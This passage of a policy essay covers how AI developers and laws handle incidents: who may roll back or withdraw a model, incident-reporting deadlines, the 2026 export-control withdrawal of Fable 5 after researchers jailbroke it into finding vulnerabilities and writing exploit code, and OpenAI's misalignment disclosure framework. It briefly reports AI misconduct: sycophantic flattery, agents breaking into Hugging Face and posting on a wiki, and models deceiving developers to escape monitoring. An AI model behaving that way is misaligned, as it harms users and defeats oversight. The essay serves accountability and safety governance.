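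Someone has to decide how many harms justify a rollback, which is uncomfortable. It is better to decide before an incident, because during one the lost revenue is easy to see and most of the people harmed are not. The company can then turn the decision into rules, such as these invented examples.

| Measure | Who may order it | Trigger | Who reviews it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off one tool or feature | Any engineer on duty | A statistical alarm, or one credible report of serious harm | The incident lead, within four hours |
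| Roll back to the last sound configuration | The incident lead on duty | A person has read the flagged cases and confirmed the harm | The heads of safety and product, the next day |
| Withdraw the model | A named executive, or a deputy after 30 minutes without an answer | Serious harm continues and no sound version is available | A board committee, within two days |

The company reviews a withdrawal afterwards, so nobody has to wait for permission to stop a harm. Restarting a feature should require more authority than stopping it, because by then there is time to check the repair. The company also has to accept reasonable false alarms, because if it reprimands an engineer for turning off a feature needlessly, other engineers will wait before turning one off.

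Who can block a release also matters. The OpenAI team that objected to the sycophantic GPT-4o update could raise its concerns but not stop the launch. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch.

### What the labs have promised

AI companies' published safety frameworks are more specific about releasing a model than about withdrawing one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU law, has a firm rule for new models. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds enough safeguards. The framework has no matching rule for a model already in use. OpenAI's response teams investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. If the reasons for accepting a model's risk no longer hold, the company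 promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model.

The framework doesn't specify what evidence would lead to a withdrawal or who would order it. OpenAI has an internal incident response plan, which covers how staff judge severity and whom they notify. That plan may settle both points, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Anthropic promised in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy to "de-deploy" a model that crossed a danger threshold if temporary protections weren't enough, and to substitute a less capable one. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that relies less on fixed commitments to stop and more on published risk reports. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind will "aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

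The most specific recent trigger is for jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and it promises to add protections, not to withdraw the model.

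### Reasons to hesitate

A withdrawal costs the developer revenue at once, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people the company never hears from. Competition adds to the loss, because a business customer can often move to a rival's model within days. If that model has the same fault, the developer loses the customer and the harm continues.

Companies also worry that a withdrawal will look like an admission of guilt. In US federal courts this worry is partly misplaced, because the rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective. This protection does not cover internal messages about the fault, and a company that investigates thoroughly will write more of them.

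Fines can change a company's decision only if they are large enough. California's frontier AI law caps them at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 53 minutes. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $300 million for the same company.

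Another approach is to protect those who report problems. In US aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI would encourage companies to report near misses, although regulators would have to exclude deliberate violations. California already protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. A shared severity scale, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, could also make companies more willing to withdraw a model, because a company following a common rule is less likely to be the only one doing so.

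### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for *high-risk systems*, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that distribute and use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

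These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, covers the same systems, so it will have little effect until then.

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine providers that don't comply.

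| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Waiting for the high-risk rules |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Applies to companies that signed |
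| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified. It might have qualified under the EU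 code, which covers serious harm to mental health, if OpenAI had linked a particular case to the model.

The New York deadline comes from *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which also notes that a developer can state in its report which parts of an incident were under someone else's control. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). The law's starting date comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can accept federal reporting rules as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

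Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the few details California requires in each incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A regulator who received two such reports might be unable to tell whether the same configuration caused both incidents or how many people it had served. Adding the configuration identifier and the number of people served would fix this with little effort from a developer that already records them.

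Most of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, so a company that traces faults slowly gets more time to report. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, ten days after the break-in began. If the code's five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report, whereas a company with better records might have had to report by 15 July. Requiring automatic logs, as the EU plans to do for high-risk systems, reduces this advantage.

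None of these rules requires a developer to tell the individual people who received a faulty model's answers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The only large forced withdrawal so far took place under a law written to control exports. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

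The order took effect immediately, and within hours Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on staff access could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner had shown the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company had refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered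 export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor. It later tested other models, and every one, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In terms of the formula above, the two sides disagreed about L. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable prevented almost nothing and took away a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to test. The government's public statements were less specific.

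Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the part of the department that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). No other departments had reviewed the order, and Kessler said this kind of letter didn't require their review. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested Fable's original and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That doesn't rule out one serious gap, but it weakens the case that there was an emergency.

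Lawyers also questioned whether the order was legal. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is such a release, because the user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, but the rules exempt compiled programs even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from one to its source code. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible but notes that the facts were disputed.

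On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent the Department of Commerce 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

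The dispute was mostly about who should hold this power and under what rules. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same power to punish a company or favour its rival. It recommends a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

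Under the government's current system, developers can voluntarily share new models with it before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

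DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A power to shut models down can come with criteria for using it, and the June episode suggests that those criteria should also cover how a model returns to service.

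### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI acknowledged its agents' posts on DseWiki in September 2026, it promised that a standard for reporting such behaviour would follow within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. It also notes that the EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that agents filling a wiki do not clearly fit either category.

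OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, covers how the company will track and investigate cases in which a model behaves in ways the company didn't intend. It sets out which cases OpenAI will report, how the company will decide on disclosure and what each report will contain. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, all on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company is also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

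The framework fills a gap in the law because it can cover incidents in which nobody was hurt. Such incidents are often the most useful warnings, since the same behaviour may do more damage when a more capable model repeats it. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI judges its own cases. Outsiders can test it by checking whether incidents they find themselves, as they did on the wiki, also appear in OpenAI's reports.
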